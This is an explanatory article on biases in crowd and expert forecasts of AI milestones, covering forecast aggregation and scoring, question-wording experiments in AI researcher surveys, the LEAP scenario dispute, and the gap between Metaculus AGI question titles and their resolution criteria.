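# Biases in crowd forecasts of AI milestones

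## How crowd forecasts of AI milestones are made and scored

Crowd forecasts of AI milestones are published estimates that pool many people's judgments of when artificial intelligence will do a stated thing, whether it will do so by a given date, or how high it will score on a test. Four websites produce most of the well-known ones. Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers and takes no bets. Manifold runs markets in play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi run them in real money. People outside these sites also use the forecasts. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus counts its question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do) among its most cited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, treats prediction markets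 as one of the main methods for estimating when AGI will arrive.

People know different things and err in different directions, so pooling their forecasts should cancel much of the error. Metaculus says in its FAQ that this requires that the whole group not lean the same way. A bias is such a lean, an error in a predictable direction that would recur on new questions of the same kind.

### The parts of a question

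Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a typical milestone question, with a deadline of December 31, 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to its background text, the market copies a question from a survey by AI Digest. The survey asks people to forecast a year of AI progress, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains.

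The resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle the question, follow the title and are much longer. The answer is the highest qualifying accuracy reported by the deadline. An AI system may use tools, but it may not submit several answers and keep the best, and its computing may not cost more than a human's wages for the same work. If Epoch AI releases a revised Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, the revised version counts. Eli Lifland makes the final decision on how the question resolves.

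Such clauses can decide the result. Epoch AI has since replaced the first version of the test, whose page is now titled *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Another Manifold question about FrontierMath, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, sets no limit on computing costs.

This question has eight answer buckets, from "below 30%" to "90% or more". Other questions take a yes or no, a number or a date. On Metaculus, the range for a number or date can be open-ended, which lets forecasters put some probability beyond the last value on the scale. Each Metaculus question also has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and an expected resolution date, which is often a guess.

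Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. They follow the text of the resolution criteria whenever possible and treat the background as context. On Manifold, the person who created the question resolves it, though moderators overturn some decisions in exceptional cases. Metaculus labels a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. For example, administrators annulled the Tier 4 part of the 2026 question group *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* but gave values for the other three tests. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so its track record covers only the questions that could be settled.

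### From many forecasts to one number

On Metaculus, a forecaster gives a probability for a yes/no question, or draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible answers for a date or quantity. The site combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n. For a yes/no question, the published number is the weighted median, which is the forecast at which the accumulated weight, counted from the lowest forecast up, passes half the total.

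Suppose five people have forecast, from oldest to newest, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 45%. The ordinary median is 20%. The weights are about 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4, which add up to about 29.2. The running total passes half of that, 14.6, only at the fourth person, so the site would publish 40%. With 100 forecasters, the newest 13 hold just over half the weight, so a small group reacting to news can move the published number, but a single outlier cannot move it far.

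By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. This removes stale forecasts from short questions but does little on the longest ones. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022) opened with a closing date at the end of 2079, so a forecast on it lasts more than five and a half years by default.

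Metaculus used to compute a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which it retired in November 2024. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, to correct for systematic human biases. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was slightly better than the Community Prediction's (0.107 versus 0.108, where lower is better). The Community Prediction gives equal weight to forecasts made at the same time, regardless of the forecasters' records.

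Manifold derives probabilities from share prices. Traders use mana, the site's play money, to buy shares in an answer, and each share in the correct answer pays one mana. If a share in "60–70%" costs 0.30 mana, the market's probability for that range is 30%. Manifold fills an order first from other traders' standing offers and then through an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price.

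Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the simplest version, in which the market maker holds y Yes shares and n No shares, keeps the product y × n constant, and quotes a probability of n / (y + n). With 3 Yes and 2 No shares, the quote is 40%. If a trader pays 1 mana for Yes, the market maker converts the mana into one Yes and one No share, which together always pay 1 mana, so it now holds 4 Yes and 3 No. It then gives the trader 2 Yes shares to bring the product back to 6. This leaves 2 Yes and 3 No, which raises the forecast to 60%. If the pool had held 30 Yes and 20 No shares, the same mana would have raised the forecast from 40% to about 42%.

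Prices change as traders react to events. In February 2026, Manifold showed a 35% chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach at least 70%, and by May the chance had risen to 43%. One trader mentioned the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the comments and said another trader had apparently already priced them in.

Polymarket uses an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens. It creates a new pair of contracts when, for example, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. The site displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those offers are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%, though nobody may be willing to trade at 37 cents. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. Kalshi also uses an order book to match buyers and sellers of one-dollar contracts.

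Unlike all of these, a panel puts questions to selected groups in fixed survey rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same questions of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organizers know who belongs to which group, so they can compare the groups' answers. But participants can't change their answers after a round closes. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected a top accuracy of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems after the survey closed, so the panelists couldn't revise their forecasts the same day, as forecasters on a platform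 could have.

### Scores and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. In Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), the crowd gave 18% and the answer was No, for a score of 0.18², or about 0.03. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Metaculus noted in a 2023 review of its AI questions that picking probabilities at random gives an average score of 0.33.

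The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. The log score penalizes misplaced confidence much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who is wrong at 99% gets a log score of −4.6, and one who is wrong at 99.9% gets −6.9, while their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00). Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. It displays them as a Baseline score, rescaled so that on a yes/no question a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. For dates and quantities, a flat curve over the whole range scores 0. The crowd scored 55 on Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), where its median was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%.

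Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. A simpler rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of rolling a six, which has about a 17% chance. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, which is higher than the 0.72 averaged by one who says 17%.

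Here are four invented questions, scored by hand:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Log | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass 80% on a given coding test by June? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| Will a free model match the best paid one by September? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | −0.36 | +49 |
| Will a robot assemble a given wardrobe unaided by October? | 40% | No | 0.16 | −0.51 | +26 |
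| Will an AI prove a given conjecture by December? | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | −1.61 | −132 |
| **Average** | | | **0.225** | **−0.65** | **+7** |

This crowd scored slightly better than someone who forecast 50% on all four questions. Almost all of its error comes from the conjecture question. If the proof had not arrived, the same forecasts would have had an average Brier score of 0.075. Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open, so a crowd that is wrong for a year and right in the last week still scores badly.

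A worse average Brier score may also be due to harder questions rather than worse forecasting. A forecaster who gives an event's true probability, p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a 10% event and 0.25 for a coin flip.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. To check calibration, an analyst groups many resolved questions by forecast and compares each group's forecast with the share that came true. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast. If 60% of the questions in a field resolve Yes, a crowd that answers 60% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help identify which questions will resolve Yes.

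### Bias, noise and information

An average score does not show what kind of error a crowd makes. For example, if six of ten similar questions resolve Yes, a cautious crowd that gives 40% to all ten has a Brier score of 0.28. An erratic crowd gets the same score if it gives 80% to five questions and 40% to the other five, and three in each group resolve Yes. The differences between its forecasts are then unrelated to the outcomes. A forecast of 60% on every question would have scored 0.24. Both crowds score 0.04 worse because each of their forecasts is 20 points away from 60%, the share of questions that resolved Yes.

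The cautious crowd is biased because all its errors are in the same direction. Adding 20 points to every forecast would correct this, but averaging its forecasts with those of ten equally cautious crowds would not. The erratic crowd is noisy, meaning its errors have no consistent direction. Its forecasts already average 60%, so shifting them all by the same amount would only make them less accurate overall. Averaging the forecasts of many independent crowds like this one would bring each forecast close to 60%.

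Suppose an informed crowd gives the same set of forecasts, five at 80% and five at 40%, but four of the first five questions resolve Yes and two of the others do. Its Brier score is 0.20. Its forecasts are as spread out as the erratic crowd's, but they vary with the outcomes because the forecasters know something relevant. That part of a forecast is called information. An informed crowd can also be biased. If each of its forecasts were 20 points lower, its score would be 0.24, the same as that of the crowd that forecasts 60% for everything and knows nothing about individual questions.

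### Why one miss does not show bias

Even a calibrated crowd will regularly miss, since events it puts at 20% should happen one time in five. In the informatics question above, the final community median was November 28, 2025, but the question resolved almost ten months earlier, on February 3, 2025. In December 2024, Metaculus had shown a lower quartile of March 26, 2025, so the crowd gave a 25% chance to an earlier date. The medal came before that date, as should happen on a quarter of such questions. The miss would be evidence of bias only if AI milestones kept arriving before the crowd's lower quartile more than a quarter of the time.

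Even a perfect forecast can score worse than a naive one on a single question. Muehlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, uses the sum of two dice as an example. A forecaster who gives each total its exact probability beats someone who spreads probability evenly over the eleven totals only two times in three. The even spread scores better when the dice land on a total such as 2, 3 or 12, because it gives those rare totals a higher probability than the exact forecast does.

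People also tend to hear about the misses that look worst. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes a question where professional forecasters gave a 0.7% chance that a forecasting bot would finish in the top 100 of a 2025 tournament, and one did. The example comes from a list of the questions on which bots and professionals differed most in accuracy, and such a list was bound to include a miss like this.

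Ten questions are still few. If 40% were the right probability for each of ten independent questions, six or more would resolve Yes about one time in six, so the cautious crowd's record could be bad luck. The chance of 60 or more Yes outcomes in 100 such questions would be below one in ten thousand. AI forecasting seldom has that many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues name this shortage as a central weakness of work on AGI. The questions are also not independent. One strong new model can raise scores on a dozen tests in the same week, so a crowd that did not expect it will get all of those forecasts wrong for the same reason.

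## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

Everyone who answers a milestone question reads the same words, so wording that pushes people toward an earlier date or a higher score biases most of their forecasts in the same direction. This bias is hard to see on a forecasting platform, which usually publishes only one version of a question. Survey organizers can measure it with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of the same question. Random assignment makes large groups alike, so a big gap between their answers must come from the wording.

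### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a large experiment on question wording. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. They asked 1,714 participants when machines would be able to do every human task, and 774 when machines would be able to do every human occupation. They assigned the two versions at random, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey.

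The task group read about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation group read about "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

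Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together. To get a date for each group, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In every round of the survey, the occupation date was more than 60 years later:

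| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they name two other differences between the versions. Only the task group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupation group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job could easily make full automation seem further away.

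The assumption about disruption probably can't explain the gap alone. The task group's average forecast passed 50% in 2047, while the occupation group's had reached only 20% by 2051. If both groups held the same views and their forecasts differed only because of the assumption, they would have to believe that a major disruption to science before 2051 was at least 60% likely. No similar calculation limits how much of the gap the order of the questions could explain, so the warm-up questions may have contributed as much to the 69-year gap as the words "task" and "occupation" did.

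The researchers also tried an indirect method. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question. But the projection doesn't independently confirm the earlier date, because it concerns single areas of AI and assumes a constant rate of progress.

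People who cite the survey tend to choose one of the two dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the task result had been reported far more widely than the occupation result. Adamczewski recommends merging the two results, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This prevents selective quotation, but the merged forecast isn't necessarily more accurate than either of the originals. The experiment shows that at least one group's forecast is wrong, but not which one.

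AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still described the results as "coming soon" around October 2025, when a journal published the 2023 results. The published comparison therefore stops at 2023.

### A date or a probability

The same survey contained a second experiment. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and had to say in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years and had to give the chance that the milestone would arrive by then. Each person kept one format throughout. For the task version, Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

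| Format | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Fixed probability | Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Fixed probability | Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Fixed year | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Fixed year | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed year | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

People who had to name a date thought there was a 50% chance within 20 years. People who had to give a probability for 20 years said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and put the 50% point at 17 years for people who named a date and 34 years for people who gave a probability.

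The pattern holds for narrower milestones too. When asked how likely it was that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named a year after 2043.

A separate survey from 2019 found the same thing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed when 296 machine learning researchers expected machines to be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Timelines were 57% shorter in the fixed-probability format. In a statistical model that also included the respondents' backgrounds, the format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

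Neither survey establishes why this happens. Asking for a date may make people imagine the milestone happening, while asking for a probability may remind them that it might not. People who are shown 10, 20 and 40 years may also take these as a hint about the reasonable range and spread their probabilities across it. The fixed-probability format forces people who think a milestone may never arrive to give some number of years. A few gave such large numbers that the mean answer for a 90% chance of the task milestone was about 457,000 years, though these answers barely affect the medians.

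Forecasting platforms use both formats. "When will an AI do this?" is close to the fixed-probability format, and "Will an AI do this by 2030?" is a fixed-year question. If platform users respond as researchers do, questions that ask for a date will produce earlier forecasts than otherwise identical questions with a deadline.

Wording has less effect on how forecasts change over time. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast for the task milestone moved 13 years closer, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two formats. But both formats gave earlier forecasts in 2023 than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, since even the later of the two was 34 years. A shift in the forecast for a long-running question is therefore better evidence about opinion than the date forecast on any one day.

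### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of existential risk. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the first answer, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

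The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may choose a number in the millions because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. But the percentage format may anchor people too, since it suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100. A cleaner experiment would use four groups, pairing each format with rare examples in one group and common ones, such as the roll of a die, in another.

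The wording of a question can change a forecast most when the probability is small. People who answer in whole percentages must report any probability below 1% as either 1% or zero, although 1% is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. A difference of four percentage points hardly changes the meaning of a forecast in the middle of the scale, but a 5% risk is five times as large as a 1% risk.

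Experience doesn't help much either. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, such as elections. Scores also give slow feedback. A forecast of 5% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. About 60 similar and independent events would have to fail to happen before 5% began to look clearly too high, and nobody can collect such a record for human extinction.

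AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. It argues that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It would also be odd if the many researchers who gave 10% or more all meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who hadn't. The median answer was 5% or 10% for each of three wordings of the question.

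These points make rounding an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against anchoring, because all three versions asked for a percentage, and a scale from 0 to 100 could have pulled everyone's answer upward. The very low answers came from members of the public, and the institute didn't give the odds version to its experts or superforecasters, whose median probabilities of extinction were 6% and 1%. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, since the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. An effect a thousand times smaller would still change the forecast several hundredfold.

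Most milestone questions have forecasts between 10% and 90%, where a change of format can't distort them this much. The result is a reason for caution with the lowest forecasts on a platform, such as a 1% chance of a major breakthrough within months.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In late 2025, people disagreed about what a published forecast meant. In its first round, LEAP, the institute's expert panel, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute then reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and no human freelance software engineer can outperform it.

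Critics first objected that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a song as good as a record label's, and plan and book a week's family vacation. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help. Respondents could not choose a slower scenario. One critic argued that this made rapid progress look more normal than it would have beside a scenario with little or no change.

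One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario was "best matching". A world with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that one best, and a world with more progress than the rapid scenario would best match the rapid one. The scenarios also described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. Some respondents had said that the slow scenario had already arrived. A longer list would have covered more cases but made the survey more tiring, which also lowers the quality of answers. The author agreed, however, that the institute should have included the words "best matching" when it reported the results.

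This reply answers the logical objection, because a careful respondent can place any future in one of the three categories, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios with a much less demanding first option.

The more serious objection was that the 23% was a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

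Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average vote share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If the organizers score forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does, her best answer is 26%, which is higher than her 20% probability of rapid progress. If they scored by the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be lower than 20%, at the 10% share she expects in the more likely case.

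Different beliefs can also lead to the same answer. One panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 30% of his colleagues to call it rapid. Another might think rapid progress has a 30% chance and the panel will be unanimous either way. Both should answer 30%, though the first considers rapid progress impossible.

It is also unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The scenarios filled several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If some panelists gave a probability and others a vote share, no later calculation can separate the two kinds of answer.

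The institute defended the indirect question on two grounds. First, people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, which would leave no agreed answer for scoring a direct question, whereas a vote among panelists produces a result. Second, people with fixed opinions may still know what their colleagues will say, so asking them to predict those views yields useful information. But the institute accepted that it had described the results wrongly. In early December 2025 it changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

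The critic who described the problem in most detail suggested splitting the question. Panelists would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and estimate what share of the panel would agree with them if progress was rapid. The organizers could score the last two answers and still learn from the first what panelists believe. To keep the survey short, they could drop one of the scored questions.

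Later surveys have asked for probabilities. One, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, used the same three scenarios and asked how likely each was to be the most common choice of an expert panel. It also reminded people to allow for disagreement among the experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

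A follow-up question asked panelists in which year they expected this agreement, assuming that it happens before 2100, and the median expert answer was 2050. An expert who gave that answer and an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 would see only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%). Her unconditional 50% date would be several years later, around 2057 or 2058 if her other answers also matched the expert medians. Quoting the forecast as "AGI by 2050" without the condition therefore overstates the experts' confidence.

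### Figures supplied in the question

Organizers often include a recent figure in the question so that forecasters don't have to look it up. This helps those who don't follow the field, but AI figures go out of date quickly. For example, the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 gave respondents starting values for AI company revenue and benchmark scores that were already out of date.

An outdated figure in a question can lower a forecast even if people reason correctly from it. Suppose a question says an AI company's annual revenue is $5 billion when it has already reached $8 billion. A forecaster who correctly expects revenue to triple will answer $15 billion instead of $24 billion. Anchoring can add to this error. Another forecaster may know the newer figure but still answer $20 billion, because the $5 billion in the question makes $24 billion look extreme. When most AI figures are rising,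 both mistakes lead people to underestimate progress.

A low forecast alone doesn't show which mistake people made, or whether the figure affected their answers. They may have expected slower growth anyway. To find out, organizers would need to randomly assign respondents to see an old figure, a current figure or no figure. AI Digest gave all its respondents the same starting values, so its survey can't separate these explanations.

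A figure can also become outdated while a survey is open. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists about a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for the end of December. Those who answered in April had worked from the 1.5-hour record, which was less than half the new result.

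Question writers can't always use the newest number. The survey that began in October 2025 asked about the revenue of the top AI company and mentioned two reported figures for OpenAI: $10 billion a year in June and $12 billion in July. OpenAI had not confirmed the July figure, so the organizers put only the June figure on the chart. This was a reasonable way to treat an unconfirmed report, but it made the older figure more prominent.

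Other people's forecasts can act as anchors too. The same survey told respondents that LEAP's experts expected the panel's future votes would split 29.8% for the slow scenario, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The survey's own experts gave median answers of 30%, 50% and 10%. The first two are very close to the figures they had seen, but 30 and 50 are also round numbers that many people would choose anyway. Their answer for rapid progress was less than half the figure they had seen.

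### From one-off surveys to platforms

Most people in the AI Impacts survey spent about 15 minutes on it. They were paid for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and couldn't discuss their answers with each other. Forecasters on a platform can look up current figures, ask what a phrase means and revise their forecasts.

Stale figures should therefore do less harm on a platform, where a comment can alert other forecasters to a new METR result. Misreadings are also easier to catch. Readers found the problem with LEAP's scenario question only after the institute had published the results, while users of Metaculus or Manifold could have asked about it in the comments while the question was open. Surveys can partly make up for this by testing questions in advance, as AI Impacts does when it asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer. But a platform's comments help only the forecasters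 who read them, and some read only the question's title, which may differ from the resolution criteria.

The gap between date forecasts and probability forecasts could persist even after forecasters discuss a question, because they have little reason to compare it with a differently worded one. Metaculus reduces this risk on date questions by having forecasters draw a whole probability curve. Someone who places the median in 2030 can see on the same screen how much probability the curve leaves for later years. A yes/no question with a deadline doesn't show forecasters what their answer implies about other dates.

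Traders can remove some contradictions between markets. If two markets have the same criteria, but one gives a higher chance of success by 2027 than the other gives by 2030, a trader can buy Yes for the later deadline and No for the earlier one. At least one of these bets will pay out, and together they cost less than one payout, so the trader makes a profit before fees. The trades also raise the 2030 price and lower the 2027 price, which reduces the contradiction. This wouldn't work for separate markets on "every task" and "every occupation", because their criteria would differ and one could resolve Yes while the other resolved No.

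## When a question's title and its resolution criteria differ

Metaculus runs two well-known questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and the other on the first "general" AI system. News sites, charts and other forecasters quote the answers as dates for AGI, but each question resolves on a list of four tests. If some forecasters predict when AGI will arrive and others predict when a system will pass the tests, the published date mixes forecasts of two different events.

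### The tests behind the titles

The weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), originally had no "weakly" in its title. Its first version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined AGI as a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college graduate:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize (a prize for programs that pass as human in text-only conversation)
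- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big"
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

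The system also has to be "unified", so it must be able, for example, to explain how it solved an exam problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of specialized programs, but judges would still have to decide some hard cases, such as whether a language model and a small game-playing program that it wrote and trained count as one system.

The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Its tests only have to be possible for some humans, so they can be harder. In the March 2026 version, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, a system must be able to:

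- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including law and physics
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with one attempt at each

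The second list omits the first list's video game, so a system could satisfy the "general" question while the "weakly general" one stayed open because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The titles imply that this can't happen, since any general system is at least weakly general.

### Which tests AI has passed

Language models have reached the required scores on three of the eight tests: Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and the 57-subject test. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But the criteria also limit training data, and outsiders can't check how many practice exams a model has seen. AI companies train their models on much of the public web, which contains many practice exams.

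Current models would probably pass the programming test too, since they solve much harder problems. But developers have moved on to newer benchmarks and seldom report results on APPS.

The other four tests appear to be untested in the form that the questions require:

| Test | Question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Silver-prize Turing test | Weaker | The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organize an equivalent |
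| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Weaker | Specialized programs have explored the game, but with far more practice and no other skills |
| Two-hour Turing test | Stronger | Models have fooled judges in short text chats, which are much easier |
| Model car | Stronger | A general AI system would need robot hands and a public demonstration |

Some of these tests may never take place. An AI company gains little by showing that its newest model can learn a 1984 video game within 100 hours, and a robotics company can impress customers more with other demonstrations than by having a robot assemble a model Ferrari.

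The weaker question also accepts a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses decide by majority vote. So a forecaster who is sure that models can already do everything on the list still has to guess when a developer will say so, and how strictly the three judges would read words such as "reliably" and "unified".

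### How the two dates have moved

Both medians fell by decades in the early 2020s. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the stronger question's date had moved about 25 years closer in one year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put the median at 50 years away in 2020. The value for September 4, 2026 comes from a reader's comment at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The last row of the table comes from an undated Metaculus listing that appears to be more recent.

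| When | Weakly general | General | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Undated, with 1,499 forecasters | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Anthony |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
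| About mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| September 4, 2026 | – | February 2033 | AI Futures Project |
| Autumn 2026 (probably) | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

In 2023, the median forecast for the weaker question was January 2026, but that date passed without a resolution. Models improved enormously in those three years, but the question could stay open simply because nobody had run a game trial or a Turing test. The missed date therefore doesn't show that the crowd expected too much of AI.

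In the latest listing, the middle half of the crowd's probability for the weaker question runs from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. The first date has already passed, but it could still be correct because the question dates the milestone from the first public description of the system, even if the judges decide much later that the system qualified. Someone who thinks a 2026 model will eventually count should therefore put some probability on 2026.

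The interquartile range for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The median apparently moved more than two years earlier within three months.

### Do forecasters answer the title or the list?

It is unclear how many forecasters have read the criteria, and people who follow the questions disagree about it. One commenter pointed out that the criteria are quite different from the usual meanings of AGI, and wondered what share of forecasters had read the fine print. Another replied that most Metaculus regulars are used to checking how a question's criteria depart from its intent. They also thought the game test was important, because the question would be far from AGI without it. Elsewhere, a third commenter told readers that the weaker question forecasts only the listed tests, not weak AGI.

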